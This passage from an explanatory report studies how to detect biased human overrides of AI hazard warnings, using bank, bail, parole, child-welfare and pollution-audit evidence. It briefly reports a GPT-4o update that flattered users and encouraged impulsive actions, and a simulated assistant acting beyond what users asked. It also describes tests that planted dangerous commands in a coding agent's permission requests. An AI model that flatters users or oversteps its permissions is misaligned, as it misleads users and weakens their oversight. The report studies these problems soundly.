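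Review time is easy to record but hard to interpret. A manager who clears a flag in 50 seconds may have been careless, or may have recognised the batch number at once. Motivated reasoning can also make a review slower, as it did for the people who kept waiting for the saliva test to change colour. The company therefore needs times for passed reports as well as flagged ones, and should read them alongside a record of which evidence the reviewer opened.

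Reviewers could also enter an estimate of the probability of danger with their reason. Comparing the estimate with the decision and the later outcome would help show whether the reviewer set too high a threshold for acting on a warning or misjudged the evidence. A reason such as "low risk" would not distinguish between the two.

Outcomes take time to appear. The OCC noted that a borrower's creditworthiness may not become apparent for 18 to 24 months, and a faulty kettle could take as long to fail. Each record therefore needs a case number that links it to later complaints, returns and repairs, and somebody has to look for them. If nobody does, an empty outcome field will look like evidence that the kettle was safe.

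A manager can also change a finding by changing what the system reads. If the manager edits "smoke" to "steam" in a customer's complaint and runs the report again, the system may pass it. The EBA and the ECB both count changes to a model's inputs as overrides, and the appliance maker should too. It should keep every version of a report and the result of every run. Threshold changes also need their own entries, because they may not show up in reviewers' decisions. U.S. Bank's caps on alerts, for example, did not show up in its investigators' decisions. Each entry should include the name of whoever proposed the change and the number of past flags that would have fallen below the new threshold.

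Reviewers may resent software that times them, or learn to open every photograph without looking at it. But they would need to type only the reason, the estimate and the names of anyone consulted, because software can fill in the other fields.

### How people defeat a log

The easiest way to defeat a log is to give vague reasons. A manager who writes "business judgment" on every clearance has completed the form without explaining any of the decisions. The EBA's set list makes reasons easier to count, but people soon learn which one attracts no questions. It helps to require a fact that somebody else can check, such as the prototype batch number.

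People can also avoid the log by making the decision elsewhere. In the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Overrides and Second-Review Process* (2003), Dan Immergluck, a researcher and advocate for fair lending, warned that lenders could "outsource" discriminatory overrides to mortgage brokers, leaving few or none on their own books. A product manager could similarly ask a repair shop to settle a complaint before anyone files it. A monthly limit on overrides strengthens this temptation, since a manager who has reached it can get the same result by keeping the next case out of the system.

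A log is also unreliable if the people it covers control it. The company should have its auditors or an outside firm keep the log. Reviewers could then add entries but not edit or delete them, and a correction would appear beside the original entry.

Tamper-evident storage makes later changes to the log visible. For each new entry, software calculates a short code, called a hash, from the text of the entry and the hash of the entry before it. If somebody later changes one word of an entry, its hash will no longer match the one used to calculate the next entry's hash, and anyone who recalculates the hashes will find the mismatch. Somebody who controlled the whole log could also recalculate every later hash, so the company should regularly send the latest hash to an outsider. A rewritten log would then fail to match the outsider's copy.

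This protects entries only once they are in the log. It cannot stop a manager from typing a false reason, or reveal a complaint that never reached the system. The system can at least number its findings in sequence as it makes them, so a missing number shows somebody has removed a case.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has rules on logging and human oversight for "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness and those that serve as safety components in certain regulated products. A tool that only sorts complaints about kettles would probably not qualify.

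Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works. The article does not list human overrides as events to record. It specifies log contents in detail only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, and those logs must include who verified the results. If a reviewer clears a flag in separate office software, the AI system's log might not show it.

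Under Article 19, companies that provide these systems must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Article 26 puts a similar duty on organisations that use the systems. Six months is much shorter than the 18 to 24 months that a bad loan may take to become apparent. Banks keep these logs with the records they hold under financial law, which may require a longer period.

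Article 14 gives overseers the power to override an output and requires that they be able to understand the system's limits and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires them to have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. None of the four articles mentions a reviewer's conflicts of interest. The Act does have conflict-of-interest rules for the outside bodies that certify some high-risk systems, so its drafters knew about the problem, but they did not extend those rules to the people who review a system's outputs every day.

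These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The EU's latest amendments delayed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, a company that wants a useful override log will mostly have to design its own. Even after that, the minimum the Act requires would not be enough to detect a self-interested reviewer.

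### When overrides become training data

A company with a good override log will want to train the AI system on it, treating each upheld flag as a correct warning and each cleared flag as a false alarm. If the reviewers had a stake in overruling the warnings, the system will also learn from how that stake affected their decisions.

Suppose the system raises 100 overheating flags, of which 60 are real hazards and 40 are false alarms. A neutral reviewer reviews all 100, and so does a manager who has a launch date to meet.

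| | Neutral reviewer | Manager with a stake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False alarms cleared, out of 40 | 36 | 38 |
| Real hazards cleared, out of 60 | 6 | 24 |
| Flags upheld, out of 100 | 58 | 38 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 90 | 74 |

The manager lets through four times as many hazards as the neutral reviewer but is slightly better at spotting false alarms, so a company that looked only at false alarms would prefer the manager's decisions. Of all the flags, 60 per cent are correct, but in the training data 58 per cent appear correct if the neutral reviewer labels them and 38 per cent if the manager does.

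Suppose the company drops any category of flag that reviewers uphold less than half the time. It would keep the overheating flags based on the neutral review but drop them based on the manager's. The manager's clearances let 24 of the 60 hazards through, but if the company dropped the category, the system would flag none of the 60.

The company's monitoring figures would then improve. Suppose the system also raises 100 flags for loose handles, and reviewers override 20 of those. Before the change, reviewers override 82 of 200 flags in total, or 41 per cent. Afterwards they override 20 of 100, or 20 per cent. The system seems to have become more accurate, and reviewers agree with it more often. Nobody reviews flags that the system no longer raises, so no new labels correct the mistake. Replacing the manager will not help, because the next reviewer never sees the reports.

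The overheating flags are lost partly because of the 50 per cent rule. With the costs in the earlier example, a flag is worth upholding if it has more than a 4.8 per cent chance of being correct. A company that dropped only the categories whose flags were correct less often than that would keep the overheating flags, even with the manager's labels. Biased labels do the most damage where the company has already set its standard for a useful warning too high.

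Banks avoid part of this problem because they eventually learn which borrowers default. In 2019 a bank asked the EBA whether it could leave out past overrides when calibrating a new model, that is, when matching the model's risk estimates to actual default rates. The EBA answered that calibration should generally take overrides into account. An override changes a borrower's grade but not whether the borrower later defaults. If staff move risky borrowers into a safe grade, more borrowers in that grade will default, and the bank will have to raise its estimate of the grade's risk. In the kettle example, the company treats the override itself as the truth, so it makes no such correction.

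The ECB guide says that when banks have to rely on human judgment for a label, such as whether a borrower is unlikely to pay, they should check regularly for systematic differences between the people doing the labelling. At the appliance maker, such a check would have exposed the gap between 58 and 38 per cent before anybody retrained the system.

### User feedback and GPT-4o

OpenAI had a related problem with GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 it released an update that made the model noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

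In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed the new signal weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy. It described this as one of several changes that each looked beneficial alone but together may have made the model more sycophantic. It did not publish a measurement of how much the ratings contributed.

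OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model. The ratings had helped train the model to win users' approval, which the trial also measured, so a good result was weak evidence that the model was sound. An appliance maker would make the same mistake if it judged its retrained system by how often managers agree with it.

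The users were not overruling safety warnings and had no money at stake, so the episode shows only that a model can learn what the people giving feedback want to hear. The flattery also came to light quickly because millions of people could see it. But when a system stops raising a hazard flag, nobody sees the missing warning, and the first sign of a mistake may be a fire.

### Correcting biased labels

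If the company knows how often a reviewer makes each kind of mistake, it can work back to the true share of correct flags. Let *h* be the share of flags that are real hazards, *m* the share of hazards that the reviewer clears, and *f* the share of false alarms that the reviewer upholds. The share of flags upheld, *u*, is then *h*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *h*)*f*, which rearranges to

*h* = (*u* − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*).

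The manager upheld 38 per cent of the flags, cleared 40 per cent of the hazards and upheld 5 per cent of the false alarms. The formula gives (0.38 − 0.05)/(0.60 − 0.05), or 60 per cent, which is the true share of flags that were hazards. Epidemiologists use the same method to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The company would have to estimate *m* and *f* from later outcomes or from blind re-review, in which somebody with no stake judges a sample of the flags without knowing the first decision. A small sample would give only a rough estimate. If it showed that the manager clears between 30 and 50 per cent of hazards, the corrected figure would lie between 51 and 73 per cent. That whole range is above 50 per cent, so the 50 per cent rule would not apply to the overheating flags.

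The formula corrects the total but doesn't identify which 24 of the manager's 62 clearances were wrong, so a system trained on individual reports would still learn that those 24 hazards were safe. Jiang and Nachum (2020), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, address this problem for labels biased against groups of people. They assume that someone who meant to be accurate, but was biased, overwrote the true labels. Their method keeps the labels but changes how much weight each training example gets, until the model meets a chosen standard of fairness.

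The appliance maker could adapt this by requiring the system to flag reports equally often just before a launch and at other times. But a rushed launch may well produce more faulty kettles, and the requirement would then hide a real difference in danger.

A simpler policy is to train only on confirmed outcomes and on labels from reviewers without a stake. This leaves fewer examples and loses some of what the manager knows, such as which faults affected only prototypes. The company can recover part of that knowledge by having a neutral reviewer check the manager's stated facts. If it drops a category of flag, it should keep generating those flags without showing them to managers, and send a random sample to the safety engineers. That would give it new labels for reports it no longer flags, and a chance to discover that it was wrong to drop the category.

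## How to tell a biased override from a justified one

Suppose the appliance maker keeps a full log for a year. The AI system reads 2,000 incident reports and flags 200 as hazards. Reviewers clear 60 of those flags and mark 18 of the other 1,800 reports as hazards. The 60 clearances may reflect good judgment, an oversensitive system or pressure to meet a launch date. The company can test these explanations in several ways, though the easiest test is also the weakest.

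### Counting overrides in each direction

If overrides were equally likely to go either way, about 39 of the 78 would be clearances and about 39 would be upward overrides. The distance from an expected figure, measured in standard errors (the typical size of a chance fluctuation), is called *z*. Here *z* is (60 − 18)/√78, or about 4.8. Chance alone produces a *z* beyond 2 in either direction about one time in 20, and beyond 4.8 about once in 500,000.

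The skew is therefore real, but nobody had a reason to expect an even split. If 60 of the flags were false alarms and the system missed 18 hazards, a perfect reviewer would produce these figures. The company should compare the overrides with the number of errors the system makes in each direction, but it doesn't know those numbers. An even split can be just as misleading. If a reviewer makes 18 clearances and 18 upward overrides but the system raised only two false alarms, at least 16 of the clearances were wrong.

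As with the bank's loan applications, override counts and override rates can suggest opposite biases. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large American city. For each defendant, an algorithm estimated the risk of missing court or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain, which were the cautious ones, and 12 per cent of the recommendations to release, so by rate they leaned towards leniency. But the algorithm recommended release in about 84 per cent of cases, so overrides towards detention were slightly more numerous, at roughly 10 per cent of all cases against 9 per cent for overrides towards release.

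A somewhat better use of the log is to compare each reviewer's override rate with how all of that reviewer's cases turn out. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) did this for managers who could overrule hiring tests. According to Angelova and colleagues' summary, managers with high override rates ended up with worse hires overall. The appliance maker could check whether the managers who clear the most flags sell the products that catch fire most often. This avoids judging any single override, but those managers may just run the riskiest products. Unlike in the hiring study, there was no significant relationship among the bail judges between how often a judge overrode the algorithm and how well that judge's decisions turned out.

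### Giving similar flags to different reviewers

The company can rule out differences between cases by assigning flags at random. For example, it could send 100 of the 200 flags to product managers with a launch date to meet and the other 100 to reviewers with no stake, then wait two years to see which cleared products prove dangerous.

| | Reviewers with a stake | Reviewers without a stake |
| --- | --- | --- |
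| Flags received | 100 | 100 |
| Flags cleared | 42 | 18 |
| Cleared, and later proved dangerous | 14 | 2 |
| Cleared, and no harm followed | 28 | 16 |

The managers cleared 42 flags and the others 18, which gives a *z* of about 3.7. Allowing for chance, the true gap is probably between 12 and 36 percentage points. Nobody chose who got which flag, so the managers could have received weaker warnings only by luck. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a paper on algorithms in college advising, similarly recommends assigning advisers to students at random to separate the effect of the adviser's discretion from that of the tool.

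Even when cases are assigned at random, the managers and the neutral reviewers differ. The managers know the products better, and 42 flags may have deserved to be cleared. The neutral reviewers may also be too cautious. A company could try to separate stake from knowledge by giving managers some flags on other divisions' products. But a manager who clears far more flags on their own products may still do so because they know those products better. A manager who competes with another division for funds may also welcome a delay to its launch.

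If a formal lottery is impractical, a rota can work nearly as well. The bail judges worked in shifts, so which judge a defendant saw depended largely on when the police made the arrest. Angelova and colleagues checked that defendants' recorded characteristics did not differ by judge within the same shifts and periods. The appliance maker should check this too, because a rota stops being random once managers can swap shifts or pick the reports they want.

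### Following up the cleared cases

Of the 42 flags the managers cleared, 14 (33 per cent) proved dangerous, compared with 2 of the 18 (11 per cent) cleared by the neutral reviewers. If both groups judged equally well, a gap this large would occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time (*z* ≈ 1.8), or 11 per cent by an exact test, which suits small numbers better. This is some evidence that the managers judged worse, but it is not conclusive.

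The company can get a firmer answer to a slightly different question by counting hazards per flag received. The managers let through 14 hazards per 100 flags and the neutral reviewers let through two, which gives a *z* of about 3.1. This shows that the managers' review was more dangerous but not why, since anyone who clears more flags will tend to let more hazards through.

The company can judge whether the added risk was worth taking by looking at the extra flags the managers cleared. They cleared 24 more than the neutral reviewers, which removed 12 more false alarms but let through 12 more hazards. At the costs used earlier, 5 for a false alarm and 100 for a miss, the extra clearances saved the public and the company 60 and cost them 1,200. This net loss gives the company good reason to take these decisions away from the managers, even if they acted in good faith.

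The share of cleared products that prove dangerous can look acceptable even when a reviewer wrongly clears doubtful cases, because the obviously safe cases pull the average down. Suppose a manager clears 90 flags that each have a 1 per cent chance of being right and ten that each have a 20 per cent chance. On average, 2.9 per cent of the cleared products will prove dangerous. That is below the 4.8 per cent threshold, but the manager should have upheld all ten doubtful flags because each was above it.

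An average can also make an honest reviewer look bad. Suppose two managers both clear only flags below the 4.8 per cent threshold. Most of the toaster manager's flags carry a 0.5 per cent chance of danger, and most of the kettle manager's carry a 4 per cent chance. The products the kettle manager clears will turn out to be dangerous about eight times as often, although neither manager has cleared a flag they shouldn't have.

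In the randomised example, 12 of the 24 extra clearances were dangerous. Concluding from this that half of the borderline flags were dangerous requires assuming that the managers cleared every flag the neutral reviewers would have cleared, as well as the extra ones. The bail judges did not follow this pattern. Even among judges who released the same share of defendants, the rate of misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) was 6.6 percentage points higher for a judge near the bad end of the range than for one near the good end. The comparison of total costs does not depend on this assumption.

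### When the decision changes the outcome

Outcomes are harder to interpret when the reviewer's decision can prevent the harm. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examined parole officers in Georgia, who could place a person under stricter or looser supervision than a risk score recommended. Scores ran from 1 to 10, and the recommended level rose between 5 and 6 and again between 8 and 9. The study used 8,352 people with scores next to those cut-offs, where a one-point difference reflects little difference between people but changes the recommendation.

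People whose officers overrode the score to be stricter were 5 to 8 percentage points less likely to be arrested again within three years than people whose officers followed it. The rearrest rate after looser overrides was not significantly different. Assamidanov and Powell conclude that officers picked out people who benefited from closer supervision, and that leniency saved effort without a measurable increase in rearrests.

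The evidence for this is weaker than the study's design suggests. The study says officers were randomly assigned to parolees, but the officers chose whom to override, and the main analysis compares people who received an override with people who did not. The paper argues that officers were stricter with people who had more violent records and would be expected to reoffend more, so the true benefit may be even larger. But the same group was slightly older and had fewer past arrests for drug and property offences, which would suggest less reoffending. The paper's tables are also inconsistent about whether stricter or looser overrides were more common. One counts 1,254 stricter overrides and 941 looser ones, while the breakdown by supervision level adds up to the reverse.

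The appliance maker faces the same difficulty with the flags it upholds. If engineers replace a thermostat after a flag and no kettle catches fire, the flag may have been a false alarm, or the repair may have worked.

### Selective labels

When a bail judge detains a harmless person, the mistake never appears in the court's records, because somebody in jail can't miss a court date or commit a crime outside. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, meaning that the true outcome is visible only for cases decided a certain way. In bail, the records reveal mistakes made out of leniency but not those made out of caution.

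At the appliance maker, reviewers upheld 140 of the 200 flags and cleared the other 60. The company knows of 16 hazards among the 60. If it knows nothing about the 140 upheld flags, the number of real hazards could be anywhere from 16 to 156, so between 8 and 78 per cent of the system's flags were correct. Engineers will examine some of the 140, which narrows the range, but a fault they find on a workbench wouldn't necessarily have started a fire. Until the company knows how many flags were correct, it can't say whether 60 clearances were too many.

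Angelova and colleagues got round the problem by using the near-random assignment of judges in 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020. They took a group of defendants with risk scores below some cut-off, of whom each judge had released a different share. They plotted each judge's release rate against the rate of misconduct among the people that judge released, drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100 per cent. The value at that point is an estimate of the misconduct rate if judges had released everybody in the group. For all defendants together, the estimate was 14.7 per cent.

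They repeated this for many cut-offs to estimate how much misconduct would follow at any given release rate if the algorithm alone chose whom to release. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. A judge who agrees with the algorithm about who is riskier, but is more lenient overall, will match it exactly, so any gap reflects how well the judge predicts misconduct.

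About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10 per cent did better. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. An estimated 69 per cent of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, although that figure has a standard error of 14 points. Misconduct among the people the judges released was 15.9 per cent, so by these estimates releasing everybody would have led to a lower rate.

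The better judges appear to have used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and a defendant's finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

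This result depended mostly on random assignment. When the researchers ignored it and allowed for every possible outcome among the detained, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0 to 98 per cent. The method also needs many reviewers and thousands of cases, which few companies have.

A stake can distort a manager's estimate of the danger or raise the threshold for acting on it. Comparing reviewers at equal release rates detects only the distorted estimate. A manager who ranks the kettles correctly by danger but clears too many for the sake of a bonus would look as good as the algorithm. The company would need the comparison of total costs to catch that manager.

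The judges had no financial stake in releasing anyone, and they had some reason to be cautious, since a judge who frees a dangerous person can expect blame. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a recommendation of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases, and suggests that the recommendation changed the consequences of certain decisions for the judge. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* models the same pressure in the opposite case, where a judge is reluctant to overrule a high-risk assessment. A product manager's incentives run the other way, towards clearing the product. Still, most judges overrode badly even though they had nothing to gain, so a manager whose clearances turn out badly may just be bad at judging whether a kettle is safe.

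### Using errors the company already knows about

A reviewer's skill is much easier to measure when someone else knows that the system is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes such a case at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where screeners decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Starting in August 2016, software scored calls from 1 to 20 for risk and flagged the highest-risk ones for mandatory investigation. Screeners needed a supervisor's approval to drop a flagged call.

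Because of a fault, the software sometimes read a family's records as zeros and showed the wrong score. The researchers later obtained the scores it should have shown and compared the two across 11,802 calls from before and after the software was introduced. Screeners were more willing to clear a flag when it was wrong. They investigated 66 per cent of all the calls that the software flagged as mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those it flagged by mistake.

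Screeners were even better at noticing danger that the software had missed. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30 per cent of the rest. The investigations mostly supported the screeners' judgment, with social workers opening a case in more than half of the underestimated calls they investigated, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range. Nobody knows what social workers would have found in the calls that screeners dropped, so selective labels limit this study too.

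The screeners could still see the original records and had done the job before the software arrived, advantages that a product manager may lack. Even so, a later version of the study, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, detected slight over-reliance on the software where dropping a call needed a supervisor's approval. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a worse result from an experiment by Sele and Chugunova, in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

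Like the judges, the screeners had no obvious financial reason to clear a flag, and they had good reason to fear dismissing a call about a child who was later hurt. The study is good evidence that people can correct a cautious system when they have the right information and no reason to want a particular answer.

The appliance maker could use its own software faults in the same way, by checking which reviewers noticed the errors before an update fixed them. It could also plant test cases with known answers, such as an old report about a kettle that later caught fire, with the model name changed. If managers uphold warnings in planted cases about other people's products but overrule them for their own, their stake is the likely reason, because knowing the real product doesn't help them judge an invented report. The company would have to use these tests sparingly, since managers who recognise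 them will behave well only on the tests. It would also have to make sure that no planted report halts real sales.

### When people approve almost everything

AI agents, which carry out computer tasks on their own, now provide a lot of data on one-way decisions. Many ask the user's permission before a step that could do damage, such as deleting files. These requests are weaker warnings than a hazard flag because most concern harmless steps, but a user who approves one is treating the step as safe, just as a reviewer does when overriding a flag.

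Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the coding agent's requests for permission but reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes. Since most requests are routine, the high approval rate alone does not show whether users check them carefully. Anthropic therefore had a research firm run a test with 1,053 paid testers, planting a clearly dangerous command in one request per session. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

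Anthropic published these figures to support replacing the requests with its own automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The testers also had no real project to protect. Still, they gained nothing by approving the dangerous command, and the decline over a session looks like fatigue or habit. Mitchell and colleagues call it "approval fatigue" when people stop paying attention to what they approve.

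Fatigue may not be the only cause. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on every action approved 40 per cent of these excessive actions. Another group first wrote standing rules to allow, forbid or ask about each type of action, and mostly chose "ask". They faced about 11 requests instead of 18, yet approved 67 per cent of the excessive actions that reached them.

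Professional developers describe similar habits. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 of them for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, as did 61 per cent of those who carefully reviewed the agent's code. People who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents approved more freely than people who had not, perhaps partly because heavy users are more likely both to hear of problems and to approve freely. Only 20 per cent of the developers logged or audited what their agents did, so most could not run even the simplest test described here. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that scrutiny varied with trust, time pressure and the consequences of the action. They warn tool-makers not to treat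 repeated approval as a preference, because it may reflect fatigue.

Inattention is another innocent reason a manager's overrides might mostly clear flags. An inattentive manager is likely to clear more flags late in a long session, whoever makes the product, while a manager with a stake is likely to clear more flags on their own products, even first thing in the morning.

### Blind re-review

Blind re-review by someone with no stake avoids much of the selective labels problem, because the second reviewer can judge both upheld and cleared flags. It also produces results in weeks instead of years.

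The company should draw the cases at random and mix cleared flags with upheld ones. If it sent only clearances, the second reviewer would know the first decision every time. It should also remove the manager's name, the launch date and the decision. The manager's reason is harder to handle. A note such as "fault confined to prototype batch 7" reveals the decision, but removing it also removes information that might justify the clearance. One solution is to ask the second reviewer for two judgments, the first from the original report alone and the second after someone has confirmed the facts in the note. If most disagreements disappear at the second stage, the managers probably had better information.

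The second reviewer should give a probability of danger as well as a verdict. Otherwise, a second reviewer who upholds every warning with a probability above 1 per cent will make a manager who correctly applies the 4.8 per cent threshold look reckless.

The company needs more cases to detect a smaller difference. Suppose the true shares of wrong clearances are 33 per cent for managers and 11 per cent for neutral reviewers, as in the example. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the company needs about 54 clearances from each group. Neutral reviewers clear only 18 flags in 100, so it would have to send them 300 flags to get 54 clearances. Sending managers the same number would bring the total to 600 flags, or three years of reports. If the true shares were 20 and 10 per cent, the company would need about 200 clearances from each group.

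Mistakes by the re-reviewers raise the required sample sizes further. If they misjudge one case in ten, in either direction, a real gap of 22 percentage points will look like 18, and each group will need nearly 100 cases instead of 54. The company can estimate this error rate by giving some cases to two re-reviewers and checking how often they disagree, though that won't reveal mistakes they both make.

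Checking the reports that the system passed takes larger samples, because hazards among them are rare. If 1 per cent of the passed reports concern real dangers, a random sample of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. The company would need a sample of about 300 to be 95 per cent sure of including at least one. It can reduce the work by drawing more heavily on reports that scored just below the level for a flag, as U.S. Bank's staff did in their below-threshold tests. It must then weight the cases to correct for the uneven sampling when it estimates the total number of dangers missed.

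### Decisions that follow a deadline or a limit

A kettle's launch date does not affect whether the kettle is dangerous, so it should not affect whether a reviewer clears a flag. If the company's log includes launch dates, the company can split the 200 randomly assigned flags by how much time was left before launch.

| Flags cleared | Last two weeks before a launch | All other times |
| --- | --- | --- |
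| Reviewers with a stake | 20 of 30 (67%) | 22 of 70 (31%) |
| Reviewers without a stake | 5 of 28 (18%) | 13 of 72 (18%) |

The managers cleared flags about twice as often just before a launch, with a *z* of about 3.3. The neutral reviewers didn't clear more flags in those weeks, although they should have if prototypes were producing more false alarms. The difference between the two groups' changes has a *z* of about 2.7.

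This test helps separate the effect of a stake from that of expertise, which random assignment could not do by itself. A manager knows roughly as much about kettles two weeks before the launch as two months before it, but is under much more pressure to launch. Managers are also busier then, though, and tired managers may clear any flag. The company can check whether they also cleared more flags during that period on products not about to launch. If they did, a lighter workload may help more than a new reviewer.

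Researchers can look for other irrelevant influences in the same way. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, cites a study by Stevenson and Doleac in which race helped predict when judges departed from an algorithm's sentencing advice.

Another sign is a cluster of values just under a limit. Suppose company rules halt sales if a kettle's handle exceeds 60 degrees, and the testers report to the product manager. Over a year they record 31 readings between 59 and 60 degrees and nine between 60 and 61. Readings this close to the limit should fall about evenly on either side, and this split is about 3.5 standard deviations from even. Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat reported readings with a similar pattern. The company could apply the same test to the probabilities that reviewers enter in the log, since many estimates at 4 per cent and hardly any at 5 would suggest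 that reviewers made the decision before the estimate.

Honest readings can also bunch just under the limit, because engineers who know the limit will design a handle to stay just below it. A handle at 59.5 degrees may be what they intended. To tell good design from false readings, the company should have someone independent remeasure some of the same kettles. If the new readings spread evenly across the limit, the old ones were probably false.

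### False accusations

A company that runs many tests on many reviewers will find suspicious results even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose it applies five tests to each of 40 honest reviewers and counts a result as suspicious if chance would produce it less than 5 per cent of the time. About ten of the 200 tests will give suspicious results by chance. If the tests are independent of one another, about nine of the 40 reviewers will have at least one suspicious result.

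Even a single good test can wrongly flag many honest reviewers when bias is uncommon. If four of the 40 reviewers are biased and the test flags 80 per cent of them, it will flag about three. If it also flags 5 per cent of the 36 honest reviewers, that adds about two more. More than a third of the flagged reviewers will be honest.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5 per cent by the number of tests. With 40 tests, a result counts only if chance would produce it less than 0.125 per cent of the time. This rarely flags the innocent but misses many real cases. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which Wu and colleagues used on their survey, is less strict. The company ranks the results from least to most likely to arise by chance, then compares the first with a limit of 1/40 of 5 per cent, the second with 2/40 of 5 per cent, and so on. It counts the last result in the ranking that falls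 within its limit, along with every result ranked before it.

| Rank | Probability of a result this extreme by chance | Limit for that rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.04% | 0.125% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.375% |
| 4 | 2% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 3% | 0.625% |

If none of the remaining 35 results falls within its limit, the company should look further into the first three reviewers. Without any correction it would have suspected all five, and with the simplest correction only the first. Under standard assumptions, the Benjamini-Hochberg method keeps the expected share of false findings among the results it counts at 5 per cent or less. When Wu and colleagues tested 80 possible links between developers' concerns about risk and their use of safeguards, none was significant after the correction, whereas about four would have been expected to look significant by chance without it.

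Correcting for multiple tests doesn't rule out innocent explanations. A reviewer may have an extreme clearance rate because the system is oversensitive about the one product they handle. Small samples are another problem. Even with 37,855 cases, Angelova and colleagues considered their estimates for single judges generally too imprecise to rely on, so they reported the share of judges who did badly instead. They did find that differences between judges persisted. Performance in the earlier and later halves of each judge's cases had a correlation of 0.64 after they allowed for chance.

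If the appliance maker finds that its managers as a group are more likely to clear flags before launches, that is enough to justify changing who reviews those flags, without accusing anyone. Before disciplining one manager, the company should test that manager again on new cases and have someone without a stake review their clearances blind.

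## Choosing and paying reviewers so that they are independent

A company that stops its product managers from judging flags on their own products needs someone else to do it. Suppose the appliance maker hires a retired safety engineer who knows kettles well and has no launch date to meet. If the product manager chose the engineer, approves the invoices and decides each year whether to renew the contract, the engineer has a stake in keeping the manager happy.

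A reviewer's independence depends on who selects them, who pays them, who can dismiss them, who sees their report and who checks their work. Getting most of these right may not be enough. A manager who can't dismiss the reviewer can still ask for changes to a report if the manager receives it before the safety department does. And if nobody checks the reviewer's work, the reviewer can clear flags without reading them.

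### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on changing these arrangements comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where pollution auditors' readings bunched just under the legal limits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the experiment with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

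Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and waste water, and reports to both the factory and the regulator. Under the original system, the factory chose the auditor and negotiated the fee. The regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports, but it did little more than formally review the audits because it thought them too inaccurate to use. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors cannot have been taking all the measurements.

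The experiment included all 473 eligible factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 on the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who selected the auditor | The factory | The researchers, by lottery |
| Who paid | The factory, at a negotiated price | A central pool, at a flat rate |
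| Who could drop the auditor | The factory or the regulator | The regulator |
| Who saw the report | The factory and the regulator | The factory and the regulator |
| Who checked the work | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which measured again |

The flat fee was 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit. Auditors knew that each reading had a 20 per cent chance of being checked by a second measurement. Staff from the colleges, which never audited these factories themselves, took the second measurements on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's. In the second year, the researchers also paid for accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

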